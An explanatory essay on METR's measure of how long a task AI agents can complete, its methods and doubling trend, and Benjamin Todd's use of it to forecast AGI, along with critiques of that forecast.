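# Benjamin Todd on the Growing Length of Tasks AI Agents Can Complete

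## What METR measured, and who Benjamin Todd is

An AI agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. An agent here is a language model plus software that lets it run commands, read the results and decide what to do next. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous that might be, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its main finding was that the time horizon of the best available models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

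Benjamin Todd wrote about the finding the same week. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers tackling large global problems. He ran it for its first ten years and is now its president. He studied physics and philosophy at Oxford, writes about AI on Substack and advises Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. He often uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely, to mean AI that can do most valuable knowledge work or speed up AI research. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he explained that most of the wider world had not come across the arguments for AGI arriving soon, and that he was writing for them "rather than people already in the bubble". He said he did this because, in his experience, nothing is more likely to make people take AI risk seriously than believing that powerful AI might come soon. He thought METR's chart was perhaps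 the best single piece of evidence for that belief.

### The tasks

Models start near zero on an ordinary new benchmark and climb to near the maximum within a few years, after which its scores no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. David Rein, who co-wrote the paper, told Filan (2026), in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that researchers could see that the tests of 2025 were far harder than those of 2017, but had no single scale for the progress in between. The time a human needs to complete a task provides such a scale, because it applies equally to a three-second question and an eight-hour project.

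For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, nearly all from three sets. METR wrote the 66 shortest, which it called software atomic actions and which take a person between one and thirty seconds. One task is to pick which of four files most likely contains a password, and one of the files is called "credentials.txt". GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, can do this task.

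Most of the rest come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. METR used 97 of its tasks, which take from one minute to around 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a script that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about thirty times faster by writing custom code for a graphics chip.

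The third set, RE-Bench (Research Engineering Bench), has only seven tasks. They are open-ended problems in machine learning research that should each take an expert about eight hours. In one, the solver receives a language model whose internal word representations have been shuffled, and must recover as much of its original performance as possible.

METR deliberately chose mostly software tasks. Rein gave Filan three reasons: the dangers METR worries about most depend on skills such as hacking and AI research, developers are putting most of their effort into software, and a computer can check the answers. Every task in the suite can be checked this way, which makes the test cheap to run but excludes much ordinary work.

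### How METR timed the humans

METR drew on more than 800 timed human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. For HCAST, it hired professionals with relevant experience and had them work in the same computer environment as the agents. It recorded their screens and paid bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. METR's own staff did the very short tasks on a web page with a more precise timer. For RE-Bench, people instead had a fixed eight hours to score as high as they could, and METR based the pass mark for agents on the average human score.

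When several people succeeded at a task, its official length is the geometric mean of their times. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, compared with 75 for the ordinary average. METR prefers the geometric mean because completion times have a long tail, and one very slow person would dominate an ordinary average. When nobody succeeded, METR estimated the length.

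METR's task lengths are subject to two opposing biases. METR discards failed human attempts, and on the longer tasks people often failed more than half the time. Those who succeeded were probably quicker, so the official lengths may be too short and the agents may look weaker than they are. METR discarded the failures because its pay scheme rewarded contractors for giving up early and moving on, so many failures had little to do with difficulty. The second bias makes the lengths longer, because the contractors were new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues tested a handful of real repairs to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One bug took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. An "hour" on METR's scale is therefore an hour for a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer or someone in their first week at a job.

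### From pass and fail to a time horizon

Each agent attempts each task several times (typically eight, according to METR's later account of the method), and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets a threshold for passing. This gives each model a success rate on every task, which METR can compare with the time the task takes a human.

The pattern was strong. The post announcing the paper, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, reported that the models of the day succeeded almost always on tasks under four minutes and less than 10% of the time on tasks over about four hours. To turn that slope into a single number, METR fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes, to success against the logarithm of human time. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026)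 sets out the formula, which amounts to this:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, and h and β are two numbers that a computer adjusts for each model until the curve fits its results as well as possible. When t equals h the exponent is zero and p is exactly one half. So h is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Turning the formula round gives the horizon at any other success rate:

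horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For the 80% horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds four times in five, this comes to h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, led the field when the paper came out. Kwa and colleagues estimated its 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 15 minutes. The 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon, which implies that β is almost exactly 1, and with β at 1 the formula simplifies to p = h / (h + t). The curve predicts a 94% chance of success on a four-minute task, 80% at 15 minutes, 50% at 59 minutes, 20% at four hours and 11% at eight hours.

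The gap between the two horizons is roughly what you would expect if an agent had the same chance of making a fatal mistake for each minute of human work in the task. Toby Ord worked this out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Under this constant risk, the 50% horizon behaves like the half-life of a radioactive atom, and the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times as long. The measured ratio is 0.25, which differs from the prediction by no more than the noise in the data.

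The estimates are noisy. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) re-estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon on a larger suite of 228 tasks and got 60 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 32 to 106. The estimates also depend on the assumption that success rates follow a logistic curve. Models sometimes fail tasks that ought to be trivial, and a logistic curve can only fit those failures by flattening out, which tends to raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% horizon. The formula also treats every tenfold increase in human time as the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows the two as equal steps.

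### What the number does not mean

The hour in a one-hour time horizon is how long the task takes a human, not how long the AI runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it keeps its current estimates.

The 50% horizon also doesn't measure how long an AI can work unsupervised. If an agent's 50% horizon is one hour, a manager who gives it a batch of one-hour jobs should expect about half of them to come back wrong, and still has to find out which half. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR nine months later, pointed out that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. METR cannot measure horizons at that level of reliability. To measure a 99% horizon, it would need roughly 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths,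 with almost no errors in the tasks themselves.

The 50% success rate is also an average over very different tasks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

Task length also captures only one kind of difficulty. Filan pointed out to Rein that multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand and solving a simple differential equation might both take a couple of minutes for people who know how, yet the equation is clearly harder in some sense. Rein answered that METR wanted to factor out expertise. Models could already answer exam questions that most people can't, but still failed at slightly complicated errands. METR wanted to measure whatever those errands require, something like the number of steps an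 agent can string together. By the same logic, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could split them up. Debugging a complicated system can be a long task in METR's sense, because each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### The trend

Kwa and colleagues ran the procedure on 13 leading models released between 2019 and 2025 and plotted each model's 50% horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic vertical axis, the points fall close to a straight line, which indicates roughly exponential growth. The best-fitting doubling time was 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizons were several times shorter but grew at a similar rate.

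If H₀ is the time horizon today and D is the doubling time in months, then the horizon after m months is

H = H₀ × 2^(m/D)

and the wait until the horizon reaches some target H is

m = D × log₂(H/H₀)

METR chose a target of one month of work, which it counts as 167 working hours. It did so partly because new employees start to finish their onboarding and become useful at around that point, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn the background to a job as a new hire does. Going from 59 minutes to 167 hours takes about 7.4 doublings. At seven months each, that is 52 months, or until the middle of 2029 if counted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's release in February 2025. METR's own extrapolation gave a range of late 2028 to early 2031, while another version of the paper gives mid-2028 to mid-2030.

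The second formula also shows why METR trusted the slope more than any single model's score. If every horizon on the chart were ten times too long, the month-long milestone would come 23 months later, because ten is about 3.3 doublings. That is a fairly small delay for so large an error. An error in the doubling time matters more because it multiplies the whole wait.

The uncertain part was the doubling time. METR's range accounts for noise in the data, but Kwa and colleagues attributed most of their uncertainty to two things it leaves out, possible changes in the trend and differences between real work and tidy, automatically scored tasks (agents did worse on the tasks METR rated as messier). They also saw signs that the pace had already picked up. A line fitted to the 2024 and 2025 models alone was steeper and brought the month-long milestone forward by about two and a half years, but METR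 had low confidence in it because it was based on only seven models. With a doubling time of four months, the formula gives a wait of 30 months and a date in the second half of 2027.

METR's long-run estimate of the doubling time stayed at about seven months with its larger task suite of January 2026, though METR did not retest the earliest models and kept their old scores. It estimated shorter doubling times for recent models, at 131 days (a little over four months) for those released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

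## Why Todd called it the most important graph for AGI timelines

Todd published his post on 20 March 2025, the day after METR announced its results. He wrote that METR's graph, projected forward, "appears to get us to 'AGI' by 2028". He called it perhaps the most important single piece of evidence for short timelines, meaning forecasts in which AGI is only a few years away. A commenter under Kwa and colleagues' announcement used almost the same words and also named 2028, but reached that date by assuming that each doubling would take about 10% less time than the last. Todd extended the trend without assuming it would speed up, then argued about what AI would be able to do by then.

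### The argument

Todd cared most about AI's ability to do AI research. Once AI can do that, it can help build better AI, and progress continues or speeds up. Todd thought progress would slow if AI hadn't reached that point by about 2030, so he read METR's chart mainly as a measure of how far away that point was.

Todd began with RE-Bench, the seven machine learning research problems in METR's suite. In late 2024, agents built on OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat human experts on these problems when both had two hours. After that, the agents stopped improving while the humans kept improving. But six months earlier, GPT-4o had managed only tasks that take a person about 30 minutes. He thought this result had done more than any other in 2024 to shorten the timelines of the forecasters he follows, and METR's chart now showed it as part of a six-year trend.

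The chart also helped Todd explain why models that were already better than many experts at answering science and maths questions had automated so little work. He said that most valuable work doesn't come in well-defined, hour-long pieces. People have to work out what needs doing, coordinate with a team and stay with a project for days or weeks. Even getting a shelf installed means choosing a design that fits the room, hiring a contractor, agreeing a price and checking the work, and the AI of early 2025 was very bad at all of this. Kwa and colleagues gave a similar explanation but put more weight on reliability, since even the best models could reliably complete only tasks of a few minutes.

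The chart supports only part of Todd's explanation. METR's tasks are well defined and need little background, so a rising line shows progress on longer tasks, but not necessarily on vaguer tasks or those that depend on months of context.

If the trend continued, AI would be able to finish multi-week tasks by itself. Todd argued that a chatbot makes one worker slightly more productive, but people could manage agents like these much as they manage staff, and could take on hundreds of them instantly. With a little oversight, the agents could probably handle even a multi-year project such as a PhD thesis, because people can break it into chunks of weeks or months. If every human AI researcher had ten digital engineers that could each complete multi-week projects, the field's productivity could more than double. This could start a feedback loop, with better AI speeding up AI research.

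Todd thought the trend was more likely than not to last until 2028, because the inputs to AI progress would keep growing until then. In 2025 he estimated that each year developers were using four times as much computing power for training and better algorithms were making it three times as effective, a twelvefold gain overall. A training run in 2028 might cost $10 billion, which the largest technology companies could pay out of their profits. He expected the extra investment to produce models that see better, plan better and stick to their goals.

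After that, growth at this speed becomes much harder. By Todd's estimate, AI chips would use 4% or more of US electricity by 2028 if sales held steady, and another tenfold increase would take that to 40%. Research staff can't keep multiplying forever either. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025. The argument therefore depends on AI either generating enough revenue by around 2030 to pay for its next round of training, or doing enough of the research itself by then.

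### The same trend in "The case for AGI by 2030"

Todd used the trend again that spring in a longer article, *The case for AGI by 2030*. He considered the strongest case against him to be that AI would become superhuman at clearly defined tasks but stay poor at long, ill-defined ones, and his main counterargument was METR's graph. He also made a nearer-term forecast that the time horizon would grow from 30 minutes at the end of 2024 to six hours at the end of 2026. That is 3.6 doublings in 24 months, or one every 6.7 months, so he was relying on METR's long-run trend and not the faster recent one.

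He has since revised the article and its title. In the October 2026 version, 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, he uses a four-month doubling time and starts from the 80% horizon, which he puts at three hours in September 2026. This gives him month-long tasks in 2028 and multi-year tasks a year or two later. Going from three hours to a 167-hour working month takes 5.8 doublings, or 23 months, which leads to August 2028, so his arithmetic holds up. This forecast is much stronger than the one in his original post because the tasks are twice as long and the success rate is 80% instead of 50%.

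Todd has also become more cautious about what such a forecast would mean. In March 2025 he mentioned multi-week tasks and "AGI" close together. Now he writes that a model able to do year-long coding tasks could probably do messier knowledge work lasting days or weeks, which "wouldn't quite be AGI, but it would be close". Part of the change is in how he defines AGI. The 2025 article defined it roughly as matching human performance at most knowledge work, while the new one defines it as doing almost all cognitive tasks better than humans.

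Todd now considers other evidence alongside METR's chart. He first extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI companies, which is around $100 billion a year and has more than tripled annually. On that trend it would reach $10 trillion around 2030, and he thinks systems earning that much would probably be close to AGI. He very roughly gives a 40% chance to AI having transformative effects in the next few years, 30% to a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% to everything else. He warns that these estimates can shift by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

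### Checking the dates

If the horizon was one hour in March 2025 and doubles every seven months, it will have doubled 6.3 times by November 2028 and reached about 78 hours, or two working weeks. Two years later it will be about 840 hours, or five working months. Todd's original projection of "multi-week tasks by late 2028" is consistent with this calculation, though only just, and so is his forecast of multi-month projects two years after that. With a doubling time of four months, the horizon would reach two weeks by about April 2027 and five months by about June 2028.

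One reason for caution is that some past doublings may have been easier than future ones. The length of tasks models could complete grew from a few minutes with GPT-4 to about half an hour in late 2024, almost exactly the range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI.

METR drew much the same conclusion from the same trend. Kwa and colleagues wrote that if it held for another two to four years, agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks, and by the end of the decade, month-long projects. They gave no date for AGI. Todd did, though his post is more cautious later on than in its opening. He thought that by 2030 AI might complete well-defined one-month tasks half the time and still be unable to do messier ones reliably, with human leaders remaining "a crucial bottleneck".

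### From two-week tasks to AGI

*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* objects to this step. According to that essay, METR's study had little bearing on AGI, except as evidence against the most aggressive forecasts, but many people misread it as confirming that AI able to replace most workers, or at least most remote workers, would arrive within five years. The study counts against the aggressive forecasts because, on the seven-month trend, the horizon would be only eight hours at the end of 2026. Anyone expecting AGI by then had to believe that AI could replace most remote workers while failing half of all day-long software tasks.

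To get from two-week tasks to AGI, Todd needs several further premises. One is that progress on software tasks carries over to other work, which the next section examines. Another is that people can break longer projects into two-week pieces. But METR only counts a task as long if nobody can trivially split it into independent parts. If a supervisor could cut a thesis into separate two-week assignments, it would not be a multi-year task in METR's sense, and agents with a two-week horizon could do it. Most theses can't be divided so easily, because someone has to decide what the pieces are and remember in the tenth month why an experiment failed in the second. Todd's "little oversight" has to cover all of this work, and we can't tell from METR's data how much there would be.

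One of the METR paper's main authors raised a related problem in a METR (2026) note. All of METR's tasks are self-contained, while most months-long human projects involve working with others. Because METR has no tasks that involve going back and forth with a person, there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or someone who works entirely alone. The author called speculation about such long horizons "fraught".

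Todd's argument also depends on agents that can complete multi-week tasks greatly speeding up AI research. The same METR author warned that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. Even if people have to step in half as often, the failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to sort out.

Computing power also limits AI progress, which is why Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) that making AI researchers 1.6 times as productive would speed up progress only about 1.2 times. If the same relationship held further up, doubling their productivity would speed up progress by about 30%, which is noticeable but not explosive. In the October 2026 article, he cites modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI has to make coders at AI companies 20 times as productive before progress accelerates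 noticeably. Given these later figures, Todd's original claim that ten digital engineers per researcher could start a feedback loop looks too generous. His date holds up better, since the group's extrapolation reaches the twentyfold gain in 2028.

### How reliable would the agents be?

Todd added in brackets that by late 2028 AI would also do multi-day tasks "with close to 100% reliability". This was too optimistic on the trend he was using, which implies that reliability only on tasks shorter than a full working day. The best models of March 2025 succeeded almost every time only on tasks under four minutes, about one-fifteenth of their 50% horizon. The same fraction of the 78-hour horizon projected for November 2028 is about five hours. Todd also wrote that higher success rates lag the 50% horizon by a couple of years. That gives a similar figure, because the projected horizon two years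 before November 2028 is about seven hours.

Ord's constant-failure model, in which the agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake for every minute of human work, is harsher still if "close to 100%" means 99%. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* he gives a formula for the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = 50% horizon × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

This puts the 99% horizon at about 1/69 of the 50% horizon. An agent that completes half of its 80-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 70 minutes. To reach 99% on two-day tasks, it would need a 50% horizon of about 1,100 hours. The seven-month trend reaches that level in early 2031, by which time Todd expects progress to have slowed. The four-month trend reaches it in mid-2028, so his claim could still come true.

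The same mathematics can support Todd's argument, because a modest improvement in reliability can suddenly make a useless agent useful. The 80,000 Hours article gives the example of booking a hotel, which might take 20 steps. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the whole job only 12% of the time, but at 99% per step it finishes 82% of the time.

Ord later changed his mind about the constant risk. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), drew on an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a slightly more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. It has an extra number, k, for how the risk changes during a task:

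p = 0.5^((t / 50% horizon)^k)

If k is 1, the risk is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's original model. If k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans.

For a given 50% horizon, a falling risk of failure raises an agent's success rate on very long tasks but lowers it on short ones, because more of the failures come early. The table shows what each curve implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of 80 hours.

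| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of success on a 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve, with β = 1 | 20 hours | 48 minutes | 83% |
| Constant risk | 26 hours | 70 minutes | 87% |
| Falling risk, with k = 0.6 | 12 hours | 4 minutes | 77% |

The three curves roughly agree that the agent would succeed at two-day tasks about four times in five, but they differ widely on the 99% horizon. Hamilton found that METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

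It's also unclear whether the risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose half the tasks in a suite have a high risk per minute and half have a low one, and neither risk changes. Agents fail nearly all the long high-risk tasks, so extra length lowers their overall success rate only a little. The combined success curve therefore flattens, as it would if the risk fell during each task. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, and Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's success curves alone can't rule it out.

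Zhao then looked at how often repeated runs of the same task agree, which does help to separate the two explanations. The runs didn't show a falling risk for any model. For the five leading models in METR's original data, they suggested a rising risk, but this result was weaker in the larger suite and disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with people. It also depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data.

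The cause makes no difference to a manager with a mix of tasks, since the success rate at each length stays the same. But if tasks vary widely in difficulty for AI, an agent could be close to 100% reliable on some multi-day tasks and almost always fail at others. GPT-5 already showed this pattern on tasks of about two hours. Todd's claim might then be true of well-chosen tasks, if someone can identify them in advance.

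The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons has been even larger for some recent models. Todd noted in 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 14 hours but an 80% horizon of only one hour. That is a ratio of 14 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At Opus 4.6's ratio, an agent with a 50% horizon of 80 hours would have an 80% horizon of less than six hours. The exact ratio is uncertain, because METR's suite has few such long tasks, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR's curve also can't fit easy and hard tasks separately, so a model that gets better at hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. Todd still took the gap seriously, and thought Opus 4.6 should let researchers automate less than half of their work, making them less than twice as productive.

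The reliability Todd's argument requires depends on the work. An employer who wants to treat agents like staff must be able to trust them with jobs that are hard to check. AI research can tolerate more failures, because a computer can often test whether a change has improved a model, and developers can discard the changes that fail. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 97% of the time. But real attempts aren't independent. GPT-5 failed some tasks every time, and running it again would not have helped with those.

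## Whether the trend applies beyond well-defined software tasks

Todd raised most of the objections to his argument himself. In his March 2025 post, he pointed out that benchmarks can only include well-defined tasks, because someone has to decide in advance what counts as success. He accepted that the date when AI reaches multi-week tasks depends on which tasks METR picked. He also accepted that a single time horizon is a big simplification, since AI could already do some jobs that take people hours or even decades but still couldn't reliably do some computer tasks that take people almost no time. He thought a similar chart for robotics or new research insights might show AI "a very long way away".

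Todd had two replies to the worry about METR's choice of tasks. METR had checked its trend on other benchmarks, and it had picked tasks relevant to automating AI research, which is the work his argument depends on. The second reply addresses the concern about robotics, since slow progress on robots need not hold up research done on computers, but not the concern about research insights, which AI research also needs.

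His main reply was about messiness, METR's rating of how far a task resembles untidy real work. METR had found that AI did worse on messier tasks but was improving on them at a similar rate. Todd concluded that AI would still get to messy tasks, but later. He expected the same of tasks that need a lot of background, because the amount of text a model can take in at once keeps growing.

The formula for how long it takes to reach a longer horizon also gives the length of this delay. If horizons are ten times shorter on messy tasks than on tidy ones, AI reaches a given horizon on messy tasks 23 months later than on tidy ones when both double every seven months, and 13 months later when both double every four. The formula applies only if both horizons double at the same rate. If horizons doubled every four months on tidy tasks and every eight on messy ones, the gap between them would grow eightfold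 in two years, and the delay would keep getting longer.

### How messy METR's tasks were

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the revised version of METR's paper, lists 16 ways in which real work tends to differ from a benchmark. For example, the task may be novel, resources may be limited, the environment may change while the agent works, or a computer may be unable to score the whole result. METR scored the messiness of each HCAST and RE-Bench task, except those that take seconds, by counting how many of these applied. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But when METR split the tasks into two groups by messiness, success rates rose at similar speeds in both, with no sign of a plateau in the messier group.

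No task in METR's suite scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, and the average was 3.2. METR thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. So METR found equal rates of improvement only across the tidier half of its scale, and Todd has to assume that they stay equal across the other half. METR also graded every task automatically, so its comparison can't show how quickly AI is improving at tasks that a program can't check.

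The paper has some evidence that the underlying skills were improving. METR staff read 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 failed 12 times by repeating an action that didn't work, and o1 only twice. An agent that notices its mistakes should do better on messy work too. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failures, though the tasks it failed were harder. Agents also still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to look for information.

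METR's check on a second benchmark supports Todd's argument less than he suggested. METR repeated its analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repairs to open-source software, and found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for recent models on its own tasks. METR thought part of the difference came from time estimates that were too short for the easiest repairs. The SWE-bench repairs are also coding tasks that a computer can check. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out a meaningfully slower trend on the work needed to automate software engineers' jobs.

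### Why one-hour horizons did not automate one-hour jobs

Most emails take less than an hour to write, and in early 2025 the best models had a one-hour time horizon. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025), Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, asked why people were still writing their own emails and gave three main reasons: METR's tasks are nearly all software, a 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, and real tasks depend on context that the AI doesn't have.

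Ho went through emails he had received, such as those from people who wanted to talk about a possible job or follow up on a conversation about a project. A model can write a fluent answer, but the right answer depends on what people said in person and on what Ho wants. To automate this fully, an office might have to record its conversations, which raises privacy and security problems. This weakens Todd's reply about context, because even a model that can read a million words can't use a conversation that nobody recorded.

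Ho discussed the choice of software using an example from the researcher Tamay Besiroglu. If METR had studied chess instead, the computers of the early 1990s would have had time horizons of hours or days, and today's would have horizons of decades. Ho noted that converting chess ratings to hours is speculative. The example is still a problem for Todd because chess programs improved steadily for decades without becoming useful for other work, though some researchers had once thought that solving chess would bring them close to AGI.

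The comparison isn't entirely fair to METR, because a chess program can only play chess, whereas the models on METR's chart can also write essays and answer medical questions. That gives more reason to expect progress in one area to come with progress in others. Ho himself accepted that METR had found exponential improvement on the kinds of tasks that software benchmarks capture, and he thought the doubling time was more informative than the one-hour figure. Thomas Kwa, the paper's lead author, told a commenter that he expected benchmarks closer to economic value to be harder by a constant factor but performance on them to improve at similar rates, and Todd's argument relies on the same assumption.

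### Time horizons on other benchmarks

Two months later, METR tested that bet on existing benchmarks from other fields. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the best models had 50% horizons of from 50 to more than 200 minutes on software, competitive programming, maths contests and science questions. These horizons were doubling every two to six months.

On visual computer use, where the AI operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen and moving a cursor, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Ho had already pointed to OSWorld, a benchmark of such tasks. People typically needed under two minutes per task and succeeded 73% of the time, while the best AI succeeded a little over 40% of the time. A gap of 40 to 100 times means a delay of three to four years if horizons double every seven months, or about two years if they double every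 four.

Self-driving, which METR measured with data on Tesla's cars, was improving much more slowly. For questions about videos, task length was a poor predictor of whether a model would succeed, so a time horizon didn't mean much.

Todd added a note to his post that July saying METR had found "similar rates of improvement in other domains". That is fair for maths, science and computer use, but not for self-driving. Kwa had also told Ho in May that the rate of increase "varies significantly" between domains. More importantly, nearly all of these benchmarks have clear right answers, as maths contests and multiple-choice science tests do. METR's comparison is good evidence that the trend is not specific to software, but it doesn't show whether the trend extends to less well-defined tasks.

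In the January 2026 METR note on what time horizons don't mean, one of the paper's main authors estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. He also described a possible bias in how METR picks its tasks. Like most benchmark builders, METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in a year or two, so its suite may leave out work on which AI is making little progress.

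He added that developers can train a model on anything a computer can score. To build a scored test that doesn't overestimate real-world performance, METR would have to make it more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, which is hard.

The type of task may affect the speed of the trend as well as its level. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and maths, and warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Todd's October 2026 forecast assumes a doubling every four months. If that pace applies mainly to checkable tasks, the length of messy tasks AI agents can complete could still be doubling every seven months or more slowly, and the gap between the two kinds of task would be widening.

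METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, according to its page of current estimates. A thousandfold range is about ten doublings. If horizons double every four months, AI would reach a given horizon in the most difficult work more than three years after reaching it in the easiest. If they double every seven months, the gap would be nearly six years.

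### Whether task length measures difficulty

Some critics doubt that task length measures anything general. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares Claude Shannon, who took about five years to discover information theory, with Roald Amundsen, who took about three to sail the Northwest Passage. It makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. A task can be hard because it needs a new idea, a lot of calculation or the help of someone unwilling to give it, and the essay argues that there is no reason to think hours can measure all of these on one scale.

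The essay also argues that benchmarks systematically favour AI. If someone can write down exactly what a solution looks like, the problem is usually closer to what people already know, and developers can train models on it. Discovering a scientific law is different, because nobody can specify the answer beforehand.

One commenter replied that METR was reporting an observed pattern and didn't need a theory of difficulty. AI researchers rely on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the size of its training run, without a full explanation of why they hold. The essay had already conceded that an odd measure can still predict well. Another commenter thought METR's work gave some support to doubling times of less than ten months across many domains, but almost none to estimates of when AI could invent new science.

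In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested whether human time predicts difficulty for AI. Using METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 AI models, they estimated how hard each task was for AI, partly from which models had solved it. Examiners use similar methods to compare exam questions. They then fitted a curve relating difficulty to human time, assuming only that difficulty never fell as tasks got longer.

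On METR's software tasks, human time predicted difficulty well overall, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rose. Correcting for this moved the horizons of some GPT-4-era models outside METR's margins of error. But Nguyen and Fithian calculated a general ability score for each model, without converting it into minutes, and these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly once rescaled. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how fast models are improving at these tasks, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth.

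Todd's forecast also depends on the labels, because it is about tasks that take weeks. Nguyen and Fithian analysed tasks of up to about 30 hours, and they saw no reason why the same relationship between length and difficulty should hold beyond that. If difficulty levels off again as tasks get longer, horizons could rise quickly from days to weeks, but if it rises more steeply, the same improvement in ability would add much less time.

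The link between how long a task takes people and whether AI can do it is weaker in other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite Mertens and colleagues, who found in 2026 that human time was a poor predictor of AI success on a broad range of tasks from the labour market. Even within software, OpenAI found that the price of a freelance coding job, which should roughly follow the hours involved, did not correlate with a model's success rate. The METR author who mentioned this in January said he still didn't know why. For work like this, it may be wrong to say that AI has a shorter time horizon and will catch up later, because the length of a job does little to predict whether AI can do it.

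### Evidence from inside OpenAI and Google

In 2026 AI companies began to publish data on how agents perform on their own staff's work. The writer Ramez Naam used this data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart are far too high. He took models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, and converted them into the time horizons the models would be expected to have on METR's tasks. He then compared these with horizons estimated from real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as the one for OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as the one for Google's.

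Naam links to one of Todd's X posts as an example of using ECI scores to extrapolate METR's chart. The multiples of 33 and 41 come from Naam's own comparison, so they don't measure Todd's error. Todd's October 2026 article gives a fairer test because it starts from an 80% horizon of three hours in September.

Naam's figures imply much shorter internal horizons than that. He puts the best models' 80% horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, which he calculates is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's. Those estimates are therefore about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, and Todd's three hours is 15 to 20 times as long. If real work improves as fast as benchmarks do, a gap of that size would delay Todd's dates by about 16 or 17 months on the four-month trend. Naam's multiples of 33 and 41 would delay them by 20 or 21 months.

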